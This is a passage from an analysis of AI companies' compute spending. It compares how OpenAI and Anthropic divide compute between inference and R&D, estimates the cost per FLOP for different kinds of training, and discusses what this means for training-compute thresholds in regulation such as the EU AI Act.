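OpenAI and Anthropic also account for inference on their partners' clouds differently. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of that revenue and didn't pay for the compute, so its compute spending excludes this inference. Epoch AI estimates that this inference could have used up to about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Adding that much would raise OpenAI's ratio of inference to R&D in 2025 from 1.0 to 1.5.

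Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, and it records all of the revenue. This inference made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Leaving it out, as OpenAI did, would lower Anthropic's ratio from 0.66 to about 0.5. The reported ratios, 1.0 for OpenAI and 0.66 for Anthropic, therefore understate the gap between the two companies. They would be 1.5 and 0.66 if both companies used Anthropic's method, and 1.0 and about 0.5 if both used OpenAI's.

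### What a dollar of compute buys

Spending isn't proportional to FLOP, because some work uses chips much less efficiently. Denain and Wu convert one into the other with

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

They assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining and for fine-tuning on examples. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The table uses their peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s and a price of \$2 per chip-hour, within their range of \$1.50 to \$3.

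| Kind of work | Utilisation | Cost of $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples | 15 to 35% | \$1.6 million to \$3.7 million |
| Reinforcement learning, main text | 5 to 20% | \$2.8 million to \$11 million |
| Reinforcement learning, appendix | 1 to 10% | \$5.6 million to \$56 million |

An operation in reinforcement learning costs 2.3 times as much as one in pretraining based on the figures in the main text, and about seven times as much based on those in the appendix, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale. A company that spends the same amount on each could therefore be doing 70 to 90% of its operations in pretraining.

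Research also wastes chip time, because experiments fail, need debugging or leave chips idle between runs. Final runs keep the hardware busier, so their share of operations is probably larger than their share of spending. If OpenAI's other R&D got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs did, those runs took about 18% of its R&D operations in 2024, compared with 9.6% of the spending. This correction narrows the gap between the two definitions of training but doesn't close it.

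Prices vary between contracts as well. About \$5.0 billion of Anthropic's \$9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was for short-term capacity. Dina quotes the company as saying that this capacity is significantly more expensive than its long-term contracts. If it cost 50% more, for example, the whole bill bought only as much compute as \$8.2 billion would at long-term prices. Estimating FLOP from the bill using long-term prices would therefore give too high a figure.

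Differences in spending between companies may not match differences in computing capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had about three quarters as much data centre power capacity as OpenAI at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, it uses cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google, and the two figures may not cover the same things. OpenAI's estimate of its competitor's capacity may also be inaccurate.

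#### Chips that are better at inference

Even a correct FLOP count can be misleading about inference, because how fast a model generates text depends heavily on memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of AI chips had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents uses an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

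Dividing the two growth rates shows that each unit of arithmetic capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. A company could have served far more users per FLOP/s while keeping the same share of its chips on inference. Newer chips therefore make inference cheaper relative to training, but most calculations of this kind assume constant prices and leave this effect out.

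### A check from token counts

Token counts give a check that doesn't require any prices. For one model,

$$\frac{\text{inference compute}}{\text{training compute}} = \frac{2ND_{\text{inf}}}{6ND} = \frac{D_{\text{inf}}}{3D}$$

The number of parameters cancels, which is useful because companies rarely publish it. The training compute here is the final run, without experiments.

In February 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. People often quote this figure as 100 billion tokens, which would be 36.5 trillion tokens a year. OpenAI hasn't said how much text it used to train GPT-4, its main model at the time. A training budget of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP implies 8.2 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 14 trillion at the 60 that suits a mixture-of-experts model with 8x sparsity. Training takes about three times as much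 compute per token as inference, so a year of inference would use between 0.9 and 1.5 times as much compute as training. Counting 1.4 tokens for each word raises the ratio to between 1.2 and 2.1.

That is close to an even split, but the estimate leaves out two large factors with opposite effects. Altman counted only the text the models wrote. If they read three tokens for each one they wrote, they processed four times as many tokens as he counted. On the other hand, free ChatGPT users got GPT-3.5, which was probably much smaller than GPT-4. If 80% of the tokens went through a model a tenth of GPT-4's size, the average token took only 28% as much compute. With these made-up but plausible numbers, the two corrections nearly cancel.

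In 2024, OpenAI spent 3.8 times as much on inference as on its final training runs. The two results agree if an operation cost two to four times as much in inference as in training, which is plausible because chips generate text inefficiently. But the comparison is rough, because OpenAI's training spending that year went to later models such as GPT-4.5.

Altman's figure is far out of date. OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled in 2025 alone, and agents now read and write much more text per task. A newer count could be compared with $3D/365$ tokens a day, the rate at which a year of inference uses as much compute as the final training run. That is about 120 billion tokens a day for a model trained on 15 trillion, like Llama 3.1 405B, and 1.3 trillion a day for one trained on 160 trillion, as in Nesov's estimate for 2026. These rates are for a single model, so a provider's total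 would first have to be divided among its models. The total may also include text that the provider didn't process again because it had kept the intermediate results from an earlier request.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws single out models by their training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that growing use of inference undermines such thresholds, because a model just below the threshold can match a larger model if it gets more compute for each answer. If ten times as much inference compute made up for a tenfold reduction in training compute, a model trained with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could match one trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$.

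Using extra inference to avoid regulation is expensive because it adds a cost to every answer, so a company with many users has good reason to train a larger model and cross the limit. But someone who wants help with a single attack needs only a few answers and may not care if each one costs ten times as much. A stronger objection to this approach is that extra inference can't always replace training. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, it helped very little on the hardest questions, which may be the ones that matter most for dangerous abilities.

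Reinforcement learning and synthetic data are easier to deal with, because a law can require their compute to be counted. The AI Act includes pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning in a model's training compute. A regulator who counted only the $6N$ FLOP for learning from each token, and not the $2N$ to $4N$ for writing and scoring it, would miss 25 to 40% of the compute in reinforcement learning.

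Defenders of compute limits also point out that the limits are meant as a first filter. Regulators can estimate training compute before a model exists, then directly test the few models above the limit. A filter can be useful even if it misses some capable models, provided regulators have another way to notice them.

A regulator could instead set the limit by a company's total R&D compute. This would cover experiments and internal models, which a limit on final training runs leaves out and which took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024. But it could miss companies that copy the leaders. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders might reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. A limit of \$1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but not MiniMax or Z.ai, which spent \$141 million and \$216 million on R&D compute in the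 periods studied.

The evidence that companies following the leaders need less research is weak so far. MiniMax used a larger share of its R&D compute for final runs than OpenAI did, as expected if it could skip some experiments. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. If copying does become much cheaper than discovery, a limit on the final run would still apply to a follower that trains a model as large as the leader's, while a limit on R&D spending would not.
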